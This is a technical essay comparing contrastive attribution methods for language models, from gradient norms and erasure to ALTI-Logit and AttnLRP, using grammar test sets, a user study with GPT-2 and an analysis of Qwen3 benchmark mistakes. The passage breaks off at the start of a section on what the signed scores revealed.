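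The contrastive norm fails most clearly on determiners, where it scores below random in all four sets on both models. GPT-2, at least, almost certainly used the determiner. Warstadt and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters picked the right sentence in 93.3% of determiner pairs, slightly more often than individual people did (92.2%). The sets include both singular and plural determiners, and in "Phillip was lifting this" only the determiner shows that the noun should be singular. An adjective between the determiner and the noun lowered the accuracy of the neural models they tested by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

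One possible reason is that "lifting" supports "mouse" and "mice" about equally but through slightly different coordinates, so its shared evidence doesn't cancel in the norm. The experiment doesn't test this.

The failure doesn't seem to be due to chance. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* repeated the contrastive norm test on nine of the sets with two sizes of GPT-2, and the norm scored below random on all four determiner sets with both models. For a determiner right before a regular noun, the MRR was 0.363 on the 124-million-parameter model and 0.255 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

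The 2022 results are much closer to those for the small model, although Yin and Neubig name the large one. Over the nine sets, the average gap is about 0.01 for the small model and about 0.06 for the large model. Yin and Neubig may have used the small model by accident, but this is only a guess, because their contrastive gradient × input results match neither size well. The pattern for the norm is similar in both sizes.

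### Does the contrast help more with distant evidence?

Yin and Neubig also compared each set's distance with the gain in MRR from the contrast. For gradient norm, the correlation was 0.73 on GPT-2 and 0.41 on GPT-Neo. They suggest that contrastive explanations better capture decisions that depend on more distant context.

With eleven sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the GPT-2 result is significant, unlike the GPT-Neo result. On GPT-2, the contrast lowers the MRR in the four sets where the deciding word is right next to the prediction, or nearly so, and raises it in the other seven.

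However, the gain is the contrastive norm's score minus the plain norm's, so it can grow because the plain norm gets worse. The determiner sets are best for checking this, because adding an adjective increases the distance and changes little else. For regular nouns on GPT-2, the adjective turns a loss of 0.192 into a gain of 0.030, but both scores fall. The contrastive norm drops from 0.406 to 0.267, and the plain norm drops much further, from 0.598 to 0.237.

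We would expect this if the plain norm tends to favour the last word of the prompt, as gradient × input does with "from" in the prompt about the dog. That tendency would help the plain norm when the last word is the determiner and hurt it when the last word is an adjective. On GPT-Neo the plain norm does badly even when the determiner comes last (0.287), so it has no such advantage to lose, which may be why the correlation is weaker there.

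Distance is also hard to separate from everything else that varies between the sets. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The implausibility is probably harmless here, since both continuations follow the same odd prompt. The lack of variety matters more because, in the examples for pronouns, "ever" and subjects, the deciding word is at or near the start of the sentence, and a score that favoured early words would do well on them.

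The evidence that the contrastive norm can pick out distant words at all is somewhat better. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, the norm reached an MRR of 0.47 to 0.54 on the larger GPT-2 for sentences where the subject came 8 to 16 tokens before the verb, compared with 0.23 to 0.35 for random scores. That comparison doesn't include the plain gradient norm, so it can't show whether the contrast was responsible for the result.

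### A head start for scores that are never negative

The contrast looks far more successful by the dot product than by MRR. It raises the norm's average dot product from 0.35 to 0.50 on GPT-2 and improves the result in every set on both models. This includes determiners right before a regular noun, where the dot product on GPT-2 rises from 0.239 to 0.275 while the MRR drops from 0.598 to 0.406. The two can move in opposite directions because the dot product measures share and MRR measures rank. A word with 24% of the total may rank first when the rest is spread evenly, while a word with 28% may rank second when another word has 50%.

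*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* points out that the dot product also favours the gradient norm over signed scores, because the norm gives only positive scores. Even random scores between 0 and 1 get an average dot product of 0.35 on GPT-2. If each random score were equally likely to be positive or negative, the average would be 0, even though the scores would contain no less information about the sentence.

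This reverses the order of the methods. On GPT-2, the contrastive norm scores 0.50 by the dot product, far ahead of contrastive gradient × input at 0.15, which appears to be worse than random. By MRR, contrastive gradient × input (0.64) is ahead of the contrastive norm (0.60), and both beat random (0.58).

For this reason, the later paper dropped the dot product. It also dropped the probes-needed metric because it was largely redundant with MRR, leaving only MRR. This removes most of the bias, but one difference remains. MRR ranks words from the highest score to the lowest, so a strongly negative score ends up last. If word two of the three-word model is the deciding word, it ties for first by the contrastive norm but comes last by its contribution to the lead.

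Whether that is unfair depends on what we want from the score. In these sentence pairs, the deciding word should favour the acceptable continuation. If a signed score ranks that word last, either the sign is wrong or the word really did push the model towards the unacceptable continuation. Both count as failures under MRR. A norm has no sign, so it can't fail in either way.

### Right answers, wrong answers and the word the model used

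Yin and Neubig also split the GPT-2 results by whether the model gave more probability to the acceptable word. On average, 50% of the contrastive norm's total fell on the deciding words when GPT-2 was right, and 48% when it was wrong. With random scores, the shares were 34% and 27%, so the norm's margin over random was if anything larger for the wrong answers. The dot product of contrastive gradient × input, however, fell from 0.36 for right answers to −0.05 for wrong ones.

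If a model prefers "himself" after "Katherine can't help", the name "Katherine" may have pushed it towards "herself" but been outweighed by the rest of the prompt, or the name itself may have pushed it towards "himself". The contrastive norm can be the same in both cases. A high MRR means that the score often ranked the deciding word near the top, but it doesn't measure the direction in which that word pushed the model.

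It also doesn't show that the model used the word. The rules mark the word an English speaker would point to, but a sentence can contain more than one clue. In "Many people have hidden away", the rule marks "people", but "many" already shows that the verb should be plural. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* left out two of the subject-verb sets because so many of their sentences have this form. If a model relied on "many", a faithful score would rank "many" first, which would lower its MRR. The plain norm has its highest MRR on these two sets for both models.

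In their preprint, Yin and Neubig gave the norms' weaker results on probes needed and MRR as a second reason for leaving them out of the user study. The published version omits this reason.

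## Predicting GPT-2's choice from coloured words: gradient × input and erasure

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict what GPT-2 will do. Ten students read prompts in which some words were red and others blue, and guessed which of two next words GPT-2 had preferred. The colours came from gradient × input and erasure, two scores that can be positive or negative. The study did not include the gradient norms, so it can't show whether people predict less accurately from scores without a sign.

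### What a positive or negative score means

Gradient × input is the dot product of a word's gradient and its embedding x:

- plain: g_t · x
- contrastive: (g_t − g_f) · x

Erasure runs the model twice, once on the full prompt and once with zeros in place of the word's embedding, and takes the difference:

- plain: target's logit with the word − target's logit without it
- contrastive: target's lead with the word − target's lead without it

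A positive plain score means that the word raises the target's logit, and a negative score means that the word lowers it. A positive contrastive score means that the word raises the target's logit relative to the foil's. The word may still lower the target's logit, as long as it lowers the foil's by more.

Gradient × input and erasure always agree in the three-word linear model. Word two gets −2 from both plain scores and −1 from both contrastive ones. In GPT-2 they can disagree, because erasure measures how the output changes when the embedding is set to zero, while gradient × input estimates that change as if the output kept changing at its current rate until the embedding reached zero.

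Suppose a word's embedding is a single number, x = 3, and the word adds 4x − x² to the target's logit, which comes to 3. The rate of change at that point is 4 − 2x = −2, so gradient × input is −6, while erasure is +3. Each is right about a different change. Shrinking x from 3 to 2.9 raises the logit by 0.19, but shrinking it to 0 lowers the logit by 3. Someone who wants to know what the model would have done without the word needs the sign that erasure gives. (Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the rate over the whole path from zero, which gives +3 here.)

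### Zero as the reference point

Both scores compare the word with a zero vector. Zero can mean black for a grey pixel, but it has no obvious meaning for a word, because a language model learns its embeddings and nothing in ordinary training makes the zero vector stand for a missing word.

Moving the zero point shows how arbitrary this is. If we add the same vector to every embedding in the vocabulary and change the model's first step to subtract it again, the model gives the same output as before for every text. But if the added vector is (−2, 0), word two's embedding changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), while its gradient is still (−2, 1). Its gradient × input and its erasure score both change from −2 to +2.

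The word's gradient norm is 3 before and after the shift. This is a real advantage of the norm: it doesn't compare the word with anything, so it needs no reference point. (It depends on another arbitrary choice, the scale of the coordinates. If we double one coordinate of every embedding and have the model halve it again, that coordinate's derivative halves and the norm changes, but gradient × input doesn't.)

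Nobody shifts GPT-2's embeddings in practice, so the two scores have definite values, but those values depend partly on where training happened to put zero. The average embedding or another word could serve as the reference instead, though each choice measures something different. In the prompt about the dog, replacing "dog" with "baby" should reduce the lead of "barking" over "crying" far more than replacing it with "puppy" would.

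Deleting the word doesn't solve the problem either. It leaves "Can you stop the from", which is unlike most of the text GPT-2 learned from, so the broken sentence may cause part of any change in the output. Removing one word at a time can also miss evidence that two words share. In "Many people have hidden away", removing "people" may barely change the model's preference for "have", because "many" is still there.

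### What erasure costs

For a prompt of n words, erasure runs the model n + 1 times, once on the full prompt and once with each word removed. The gradient scores take one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, still describe removing words and measuring the effect as a common approach that takes a lot of computation. They use such removals to train a score that is based on the model's attention weights and takes less computation. This score does about as well as methods that need many removals.

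Yin and Neubig left erasure out of one experiment because it was too slow. The experiment grouped foils by how similar their explanations were, which required 800 million contrastive explanations, with 10,000 foils per target. Even with the faster gradient scores, it took about 48 hours on eight GPUs.

The decision is a little surprising, because a single run of GPT-2 gives the logits of its whole vocabulary. For a 30-word prompt, the same 31 runs would cover all 10,000 foils, while the gradient scores normally need another backward pass for each foil. Erasure is slow for long prompts, but it might well have been the faster method here if the code had reused its runs.

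### Ten students, 4,000 guesses

For the user study, Yin and Neubig chose twenty pairs of easily confused words. Ten came from the grammar sentences in BLiMP, such as "herself" and "himself" or "cat" and "cats". The other ten were pairs where GPT-2 often gave probability to either word when the text had the other, such as "wine" and "grape" or "son" and "brother".

The participants were graduate students in machine learning. Each worked through ten pairs of words, with forty sentences per pair, for 4,000 guesses in total. For each pair, they got one randomly chosen kind of explanation, or none. The explanation was always for the word GPT-2 had preferred, so participants had to work out which of the two words the colours supported. GPT-2 preferred the word in the original text in exactly half the sentences, so someone who always picked that word would have scored 50%.

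The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, and how often participants rated the explanation useful.

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input, plain | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure, plain | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
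| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

All four explanations led to slightly more correct guesses than no explanation. The percentages are consistent with 800 guesses per condition, so the best explanation produced 34 more correct guesses than no explanation. If we treat the guesses as independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

The contrast added even fewer correct guesses, 13 for gradient × input and 12 for erasure. Yin and Neubig tested this gain with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some participants being better at the task and some word pairs being harder. The estimated gain was 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, with p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. A simple comparison of the pooled guesses gives a p-value of about 0.36, so the finding depends heavily on the adjustment for participants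 and word pairs.

The sentences where GPT-2 was wrong are more interesting because the original text can't give the answer away. Participants did about as well as chance on these sentences, whichever explanation they got. Their raw accuracy was higher with contrastive explanations, by 2.5 points for gradient × input and 5 for erasure, but the mixed-effects model shows no gain (−0.010, p = 0.460). The mixed-effects model does show a gain for sentences where GPT-2 was right (0.026, p = 0.005), even though raw accuracy there rose by less than a point for gradient × input and fell by 2 points for erasure.

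The adjustment can reverse the pattern because different students saw different kinds of explanation for different pairs. With only ten students and twenty pairs, it isn't clear whether the adjusted or unadjusted results are more reliable. The study is weak evidence that contrastive explanations help people a little, and it doesn't show when they help.

The contrast had a clearer effect on the usefulness ratings. Participants found contrastive erasure useful far more often than plain erasure, and in the mixed-effects model the contrast raised usefulness by 6.3 points overall (p < 0.001). But explanations rated more useful did not necessarily help participants predict the model better. Plain erasure's usefulness rating was 15.6 points below that of plain gradient × input, while its accuracy was less than 1 point lower.

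Some of the mistakes came from the examples rather than the explanations. For all types of explanation, people made the most errors when nothing in the sentence favoured either word. The hardest pairs were "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", which are often interchangeable.

Hase and Bansal warned in 2020 that some explanations can simply reveal the model's output. Yin and Neubig thought this was less of a concern for coloured words, since it isn't easy to read an answer off them. But a contrastive signed score swaps red and blue when GPT-2's choice changes, so the colours do give participants a clue to the answer.

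*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the predictor gets an explanation of a model's answer to one question and must predict that model's answer to an altered version. The predictor is another language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of a person. Among explanations based on attribution scores, those that scored whole sentences helped GPT-5-mini most.

The contrast may matter less when a model has only a few options. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, say, a nurse, or why they were a nurse rather than a physician. People marked eight words on average for the first question and four for the second. The researchers also trained language models to pick one of five medical occupations. The models' contrastive scores matched people's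 choices about as well as their plain scores did, whichever question people had answered. Eberle and colleagues think contrasts are more useful for text generation, where a model chooses among many more options.

### Would people have done worse without a sign?

Yin and Neubig gave two reasons for leaving out the norms, and one of them, the lack of direction, matters a lot for this task. If "Katherine" is red in a contrastive explanation of what follows "Katherine can't help", GPT-2 probably chose "herself". If it is blue, the name counted against GPT-2's choice, which suggests "himself". The contrastive norm can't distinguish the two cases.

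A norm could still have helped by showing students which words to look at. In a sentence with both a Katherine and a Robert, a high score for "Robert" might make a student guess "himself". The student would have to infer the direction from their knowledge of English, and this would work best when GPT-2 was right.

The other reason is the norms' weaker results in the grammar tests, which we can check by averaging the MRRs in the preprint's table over all eleven sets.

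| Score | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradient norm | 0.609 | 0.598 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 0.659 | 0.573 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.654 | 0.727 |
| Random | 0.567 | 0.575 |

This reason holds for GPT-2, the model in the user study. On GPT-Neo, however, the norm outperforms gradient × input, which does no better than random scores. So the grammar tests don't support a general preference for gradient × input over the norm, though contrastive erasure outperforms the norm on both models. The averages in the published bar chart differ slightly from these but also show gradient × input ahead on GPT-2 and the norm ahead on GPT-Neo.

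An earlier experiment compared signed and unsigned highlighting. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that paid writers had made up. A simple linear classifier got 86.3% of the reviews right. Lai and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights in the classifier. One group saw these words in shades of blue, which showed only importance. Another saw them in green if they pointed to a genuine review and in red if they pointed to a fake. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

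People with no highlights got about 60% right. Blue highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67), while red and green ones raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly more than the blue ones did (p < 0.001). All the participants had first gone through a tutorial that included examples with red and green highlights. This gave even the blue group a chance to learn which words favoured which choice, but it didn't seem to help them much.

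This is much better evidence that signs are useful than anything in the GPT-2 study, because the two groups saw the same kind of highlights, one with direction and one without. The task was different, though, because people were judging the reviews and could do well by following a classifier that was usually right. The red and green words largely revealed the classifier's prediction, which would explain why also showing the prediction brought no significant further gain.

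The classifier was also linear, so the sign of each word's weight correctly showed which way the word pushed the decision. The sign of a GPT-2 score isn't guaranteed to be correct, and people may predict GPT-2's choice less accurately with a wrong sign than with no sign.

### How often the sign comes out as expected

The grammar tests allow a rough check. In each sentence pair, the deciding word should favour the acceptable continuation, so its contrastive score should be positive. The dot product is a poor way to compare norms with signed scores, but it is useful here because it keeps the sign. The table shows how many of the eleven sets for each model had a negative average for the deciding words.

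| Score | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, plain | 0 | 9 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 1 | 6 |
| Erasure, plain | 7 | 1 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 0 | 0 |

The average contrastive erasure score is positive in all 22 cases, ranging from 0.026 to 0.666. The average contrastive gradient × input score is negative in 7 cases, six of them on GPT-Neo. These negative averages are small, between −0.019 and −0.133, but a useful signed score should be clearly positive for these words.

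A negative plain score isn't necessarily an error, since a deciding word only has to increase the right verb's lead over the wrong one. For subjects with regular plurals on GPT-2, plain erasure averages −0.614 and contrastive erasure +0.584. Apparently, replacing the subject with zeros raised the right verb's logit but raised the wrong verb's even more. This fits the earlier point that a logit can contain a part that all words share, which cancels only in a contrast.

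This check is imperfect because an average can be positive even if the score is negative in many sentences. It also assumes that the rules mark the right words, which is doubtful for "ever", although leaving out that set doesn't change how many contrastive averages are negative. And a negative score can be correct when the model prefers the unacceptable word.

The two scores suggest different explanations for GPT-2's mistakes. In sentences where GPT-2 preferred the unacceptable word, the deciding words still had an average contrastive erasure score of 0.18, compared with 0.29 when it was right. By that measure, the deciding words usually favoured the acceptable word, but other words outweighed them. Their average contrastive gradient × input score in the same sentences was slightly negative, so by that measure they didn't help GPT-2 choose correctly.

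Comparing gradient × input with erasure avoids part of the problem, because both are supposed to describe the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero. The two scores should therefore agree on the sign for the marked words, whether or not the model relied on them, but in seven cases their averages disagree. This is a strong hint that gradient × input often gets the sign wrong on GPT-Neo. It doesn't prove an error in any single sentence, because the scores seem to have been scaled within each sentence before averaging, and the two methods may weight sentences differently.

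A possible cause is the design of these models. Eberle and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that simple gradients give less faithful explanations in transformer networks such as GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Layer normalisation, one component that needs special treatment, rescales a word's vector to a standard size before the network uses it. Shrinking an embedding by 1% may then change very little, while replacing it with zeros can change a lot, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removal. But GPT-2 also has layer normalisation, so this alone can't explain why gradient × input did so much worse on GPT-Neo.

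## Signed contributions traced through the network: "has" or "have", and errors on benchmarks

Gradient × input and erasure score a word by how the output changes, or would change, when its embedding changes. Decomposition methods instead split the target's lead over the foil into the amounts the network summed to produce it, then trace those amounts back to the input words. The amounts can be positive or negative, so each word gets a signed score.

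Researchers have applied two such methods to contrastive questions. Javier Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* and tested it on sentences from BLiMP. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study why small open models make mistakes on benchmarks. Both methods simplify the network, which limits how far one can trust the signs.

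### The lead as a sum

GPT-2 keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the prompt. The list starts as the word's embedding, and every layer adds two more lists to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last position of the prompt, it ends up as

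h = embedding + attention outputs + MLP outputs

The logit of a word is the dot product of h with a fixed output vector u for that word. (GPT-2 also rescales h at the end, which this formula leaves out.) The target's lead is therefore h · (u_t − u_f), and each term of the sum contributes its own dot product with u_t − u_f.

Suppose the embedding is (1, 1), attention adds (3, 0) and an MLP adds (1, 2), so h = (5, 3). If u_t − u_f is (1, −1), the lead is 5 − 3 = 2. The embedding contributes 0, attention 3 and the MLP −1.

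Ferrando and colleagues next split each attention output by position. An attention block takes a weighted sum over the positions in the prompt, with weights computed from the prompt itself. They fix the values of these weights and of the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by, keeping both as originally computed. The remaining computation is linear, so each position adds a definite amount to the lead in each layer. Summing a position's amounts over all layers gives the simpler of their two scores, which they call Logit.

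After a few layers, attention has mixed information from other words into the list at each word's position, but Logit still treats that list as representing that word alone. ALTI-Logit accounts for the mixing by estimating, for every layer, what proportion of each list came from each position in the layer below. Multiplying these proportions through the layers gives each input word's share in every later list.

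In the paper's small example, the prompt is evidently "Once upon a" and the model predicts "time". The list at position two adds 10 to the logit of "time", and the list at position three adds 4. "Upon" makes up half of the list at position two and a quarter of the list at position three, so its score is

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 5 + 1 = 6

The other 8 goes to other words. The simpler Logit score would have given "upon" the full 10 from its own position.

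The shares are never negative, so a word's sign depends entirely on the lists it is part of. That sign can be wrong even if lists mix linearly. Suppose a list is an equal mix of two words, and the first word's half raises the lead by 14 while the second's lowers it by 4. The list adds 10, and ALTI-Logit gives each word +5, although the second counted against the target. Ferrando and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

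ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace the MLP outputs back to words. Ferrando and colleagues found single MLP units in GPT-2 that help with grammar. After "William described this", for example, one unit raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies", and it does the same for other singular nouns after "this" or "that". The unit's effect depends on the determiner, but ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute any of that effect to it.

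### "A report about the Impressionists"

After these words, the smallest GPT-2 gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, according to the published version of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The lead of "has" is 3.1, or odds of about 22 to 1. The sentence is a little tricky because the verb has to agree with "report", but the closest noun, "Impressionists", is plural.

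ALTI-Logit shows that the model relied on "report". The contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure all miss "report", and their results also differ from one another.

Ferrando and colleagues count this in favour of ALTI-Logit. They may be right, since GPT-2 must have used a singular clue to prefer "has" so strongly right after a plural noun. But "report" isn't the only singular clue, because the sentence begins with "A". If GPT-2 used both words, removing "report" might leave most of the lead of "has" over "have" in place, and a low erasure score for "report" would be correct. This example therefore doesn't establish which method is right.

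### Results on the grammar sets

The table gives the MRR of the contrastive scores on the smallest GPT-2. The last row comes from a different data set, with sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the next word should be "Evelyn".

| Set | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure | Logit | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.959 | 0.827 | 0.964 |
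| Pronoun number | 0.716 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.817 | 0.976 |
| Living agent | 0.381 | 0.751 | 0.409 | 0.492 | 0.386 | 0.499 |
| Determiner, regular noun | 0.459 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.350 | 0.737 | 0.646 |
| Determiner, irregular noun | 0.466 | 0.408 | 0.432 | 0.374 | 0.711 | 0.637 |
| Determiner, adjective, regular noun | 0.397 | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.610 | 0.951 | 0.807 |
| Determiner, adjective, irregular noun | 0.406 | 0.263 | 0.339 | 0.659 | 0.900 | 0.757 |
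| "Ever" | 0.599 | 0.785 | 0.495 | 0.663 | 0.445 | 0.417 |
| Subject and verb, other noun between | 0.488 | 0.617 | 0.363 | 0.557 | 0.802 | 0.949 |
| **Average of the nine sets** | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.731 | 0.739 |
| Names | 0.245 | 0.860 | 0.111 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On average, the two decomposition scores are well ahead of the rest. The same is true on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, where Logit averages 0.72, ALTI-Logit 0.70, the gradient norm 0.52 and random scores 0.51. Tracking the mixed information helps most when the deciding word is far from the prediction, as with subjects and verbs. The simpler Logit score does better when the deciding word is a determiner close to the noun.

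On the determiner sets, the gradient norm scores below random, but both decomposition scores are well above it. The determiner's contribution to the lead is evidently large enough to detect, so the norm's low scores are due to a flaw in the norm.

The norm beats ALTI-Logit on two sets. One is "ever", where the rule for the deciding word is doubtful. The other is the set about living agents, where the norm scores 0.75 and ALTI-Logit scores 0.50. In sentences like "Amanda was respected by some", the word "some" may also favour "waitresses" over "picture", because "some picture" sounds odd. A score that ranks "some" above "respected" would then be rated lower even though its ranking is correct.

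On names, gradient × input has an MRR of 0.11, less than half that of random scores, so it must usually rank "Evelyn" near the bottom. This would happen if it tended to give the name a negative score, which would be the wrong sign because the model has to copy the name from the prompt. The gradient norm can't be negative, and its MRR is 0.86.

The names also provide some independent support for ALTI-Logit's signs. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and one can score each head separately. In layers 10 and 11 of the smallest GPT-2, the correct name raises its own logit through some heads and lowers it through others. Other researchers had already found heads of both kinds by intervening on the network.

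Ferrando and colleagues also compared sentences that the larger GPT-2 got right with those it got wrong. The deciding words contributed less to the acceptable word's lead when the model was wrong, and the researchers conclude that these words are crucial to correct predictions. The result partly follows from the arithmetic, because a wrong answer means a negative lead, and some contributions must be lower for the sum to be negative. Still, it is useful to see that the deciding words themselves contributed less, a difference that the contrastive gradient norm barely showed.

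### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains that LRP was originally designed to compute how much single pixels contribute to an image classifier's prediction. It aims to keep the total relevance the same in every layer. If the target's lead is 3, the relevance scores in each layer should add up to 3.

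When a unit's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, LRP divides the unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

relevance passed to an input = (input's contribution / unit's value) × unit's relevance

Suppose a unit has the value 4, made up of 6 from one input and −2 from another. If the unit's relevance is 2, the inputs get 3 and −1. (When the contributions nearly cancel, the division can produce enormous scores, so in practice the formula has a small extra number in the denominator.)

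Language models also contain steps that are not weighted sums. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable in these models.

Suppose a normalisation step divides a list by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and we want to explain the 0.6. Gradient × input gives the 3 a score of +0.384 and the 4 a score of −0.384. These add up to 0 because doubling or halving the whole list doesn't change the output. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the 3 gets the full 0.6 and the 4 gets 0.

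Attention also multiplies numbers that both depend on the prompt: a weight and the content it applies to. If the weight is 2 and the content is 3, the product is 6. Gradient × input credits each factor with 6, so the total doubles to 12. (Real attention weights are at most 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

Like ALTI-Logit, the version of LRP in *XAI for Transformers* holds the attention weight fixed, so the content gets all 6. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that gives each factor half, so a word can get credit for directing the model's attention as well as for its own content.

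The credit that goes to the attention weights has to pass back through the softmax that produced them. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain that AttnLRP uses ordinary gradient × input for this step, which breaks conservation. This is justified because a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. With two inputs of 0, for example, it returns 0.5 and 0.5, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs.

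Arras and colleagues also show that one can compute both kinds of LRP as a modified gradient × input, by changing a few steps so that they give the same output but a different gradient. For a product ab, the program computes ½ab + ½ab and treats one of the halves as a constant. The result is still ab, but the gradient is half as large, as the halving rule requires. All the word scores then come from one forward and one backward pass.

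The table summarises what each method assumes.

| Method | Normalisation | Attention weights | MLPs | Do the word scores add up to the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Scale held fixed | Held fixed | Not traced to words | No, the MLPs' part is left over |
| LRP | Scale held fixed | Held fixed | Traced | Yes, apart from constants in the network |
| AttnLRP | Scale held fixed | Get half the credit | Traced | Not exactly |
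| Gradient × input | Not simplified | Not simplified | Traced | Not in general |

ALTI-Logit and the older LRP both hold attention fixed, which could matter in the sentence about the report. A reader can tell from the word "about" that the Impressionists are not the subject. If "about" helps GPT-2 in the same way, by shifting attention towards "report", neither method's scores include that effect.

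None of these scores measures the exact effect of removing a word. Removal would change the scale of the normalisation, which all three decomposition methods hold fixed, so a score of +2 doesn't mean that the lead would drop by 2 without the word.

### Different winners on different models

Ferrando and colleagues had also tested their scores on natural sentences in which the subject is far from the verb. Arras and colleagues found that this test marked the first subject in the sentence as the deciding word even when that subject belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects, the MRR of ALTI-Logit on the smallest GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

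Their corrected test has 29,000 sentences. They used only sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, and explained how much it preferred that form over the other. For the gradient norm, they tried both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better result. The table gives the MRR.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
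|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is the best method on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is the best on Llama. The gradient norm comes first by a small margin on the smaller BERT, an older model that fills gaps in a text, but does slightly worse than random scores on the larger Llama model. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the results differ so much between model families with similar components. Until someone can, a good result on one family is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

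They also tried to grade the signs directly, counting a word as correct if it is the subject and has a positive score, or if it is any other word and has a score of zero or below. They call the plain gradient the best method on this measure, but in their table gradient × input is ahead on all six models, with 0.50 to 0.61. Random signs get 0.50. The norm gets 0.04 to 0.15 because it gives every word a positive score, so only the subject counts as correct.

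ALTI-Logit and both kinds of LRP score below random here, between 0.23 and 0.45. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure depends on a bad assumption, and they seem to be right. In "A report about the Impressionists", the word "A" should also favour "has", but a positive score for "A" would count as a mistake. So the test doesn't show whether the signs are correct.

### Mistakes on four benchmarks

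Tan and colleagues investigated whether a signed decomposition also helps with ordinary mistakes, where nobody knows the deciding word in advance. They used AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues had found more faithful than other methods on models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral.

They collected mistakes by Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. The GAIA2 mistakes came from a model with 4 billion parameters and the rest from one with 0.6 billion.

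| Benchmark | Task | Mistakes | Usable | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Using software tools as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Maths problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Analyzing each mistake requires a target and a foil. The target is the first word that takes the answer off a correct path. Four large language models each proposed a candidate for this word, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two proposals matched exactly in 56% to 74% of cases and were within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

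Tan and colleagues required the foil to be a word that led the model to the correct answer when it replaced the target. They used the model's highest-ranked alternative that did this. If none of its ten most likely words worked, they looked at the predictions of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they chose a word by hand.

This requirement removed most of the mistakes. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds were excluded because no suitable foil was found. The usable cases are mistakes that a single different word would have fixed, so the results may not hold for mistakes that build up over many steps. The number of usable cases is unclear. The percentages imply about 55 for IFEval, 37 for MATH and 53 for EvalPlus, but the appendices list 21, 17 and 19.

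The choice of foil matters somewhat. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of twelve mistakes. On average, 7.5 of the ten words with the highest positive scores stayed the same.

### What the signs revealed

Because the target is the wrong word, words in the prompt with positive scores pushed the model towards the mistake, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the correct alternative.

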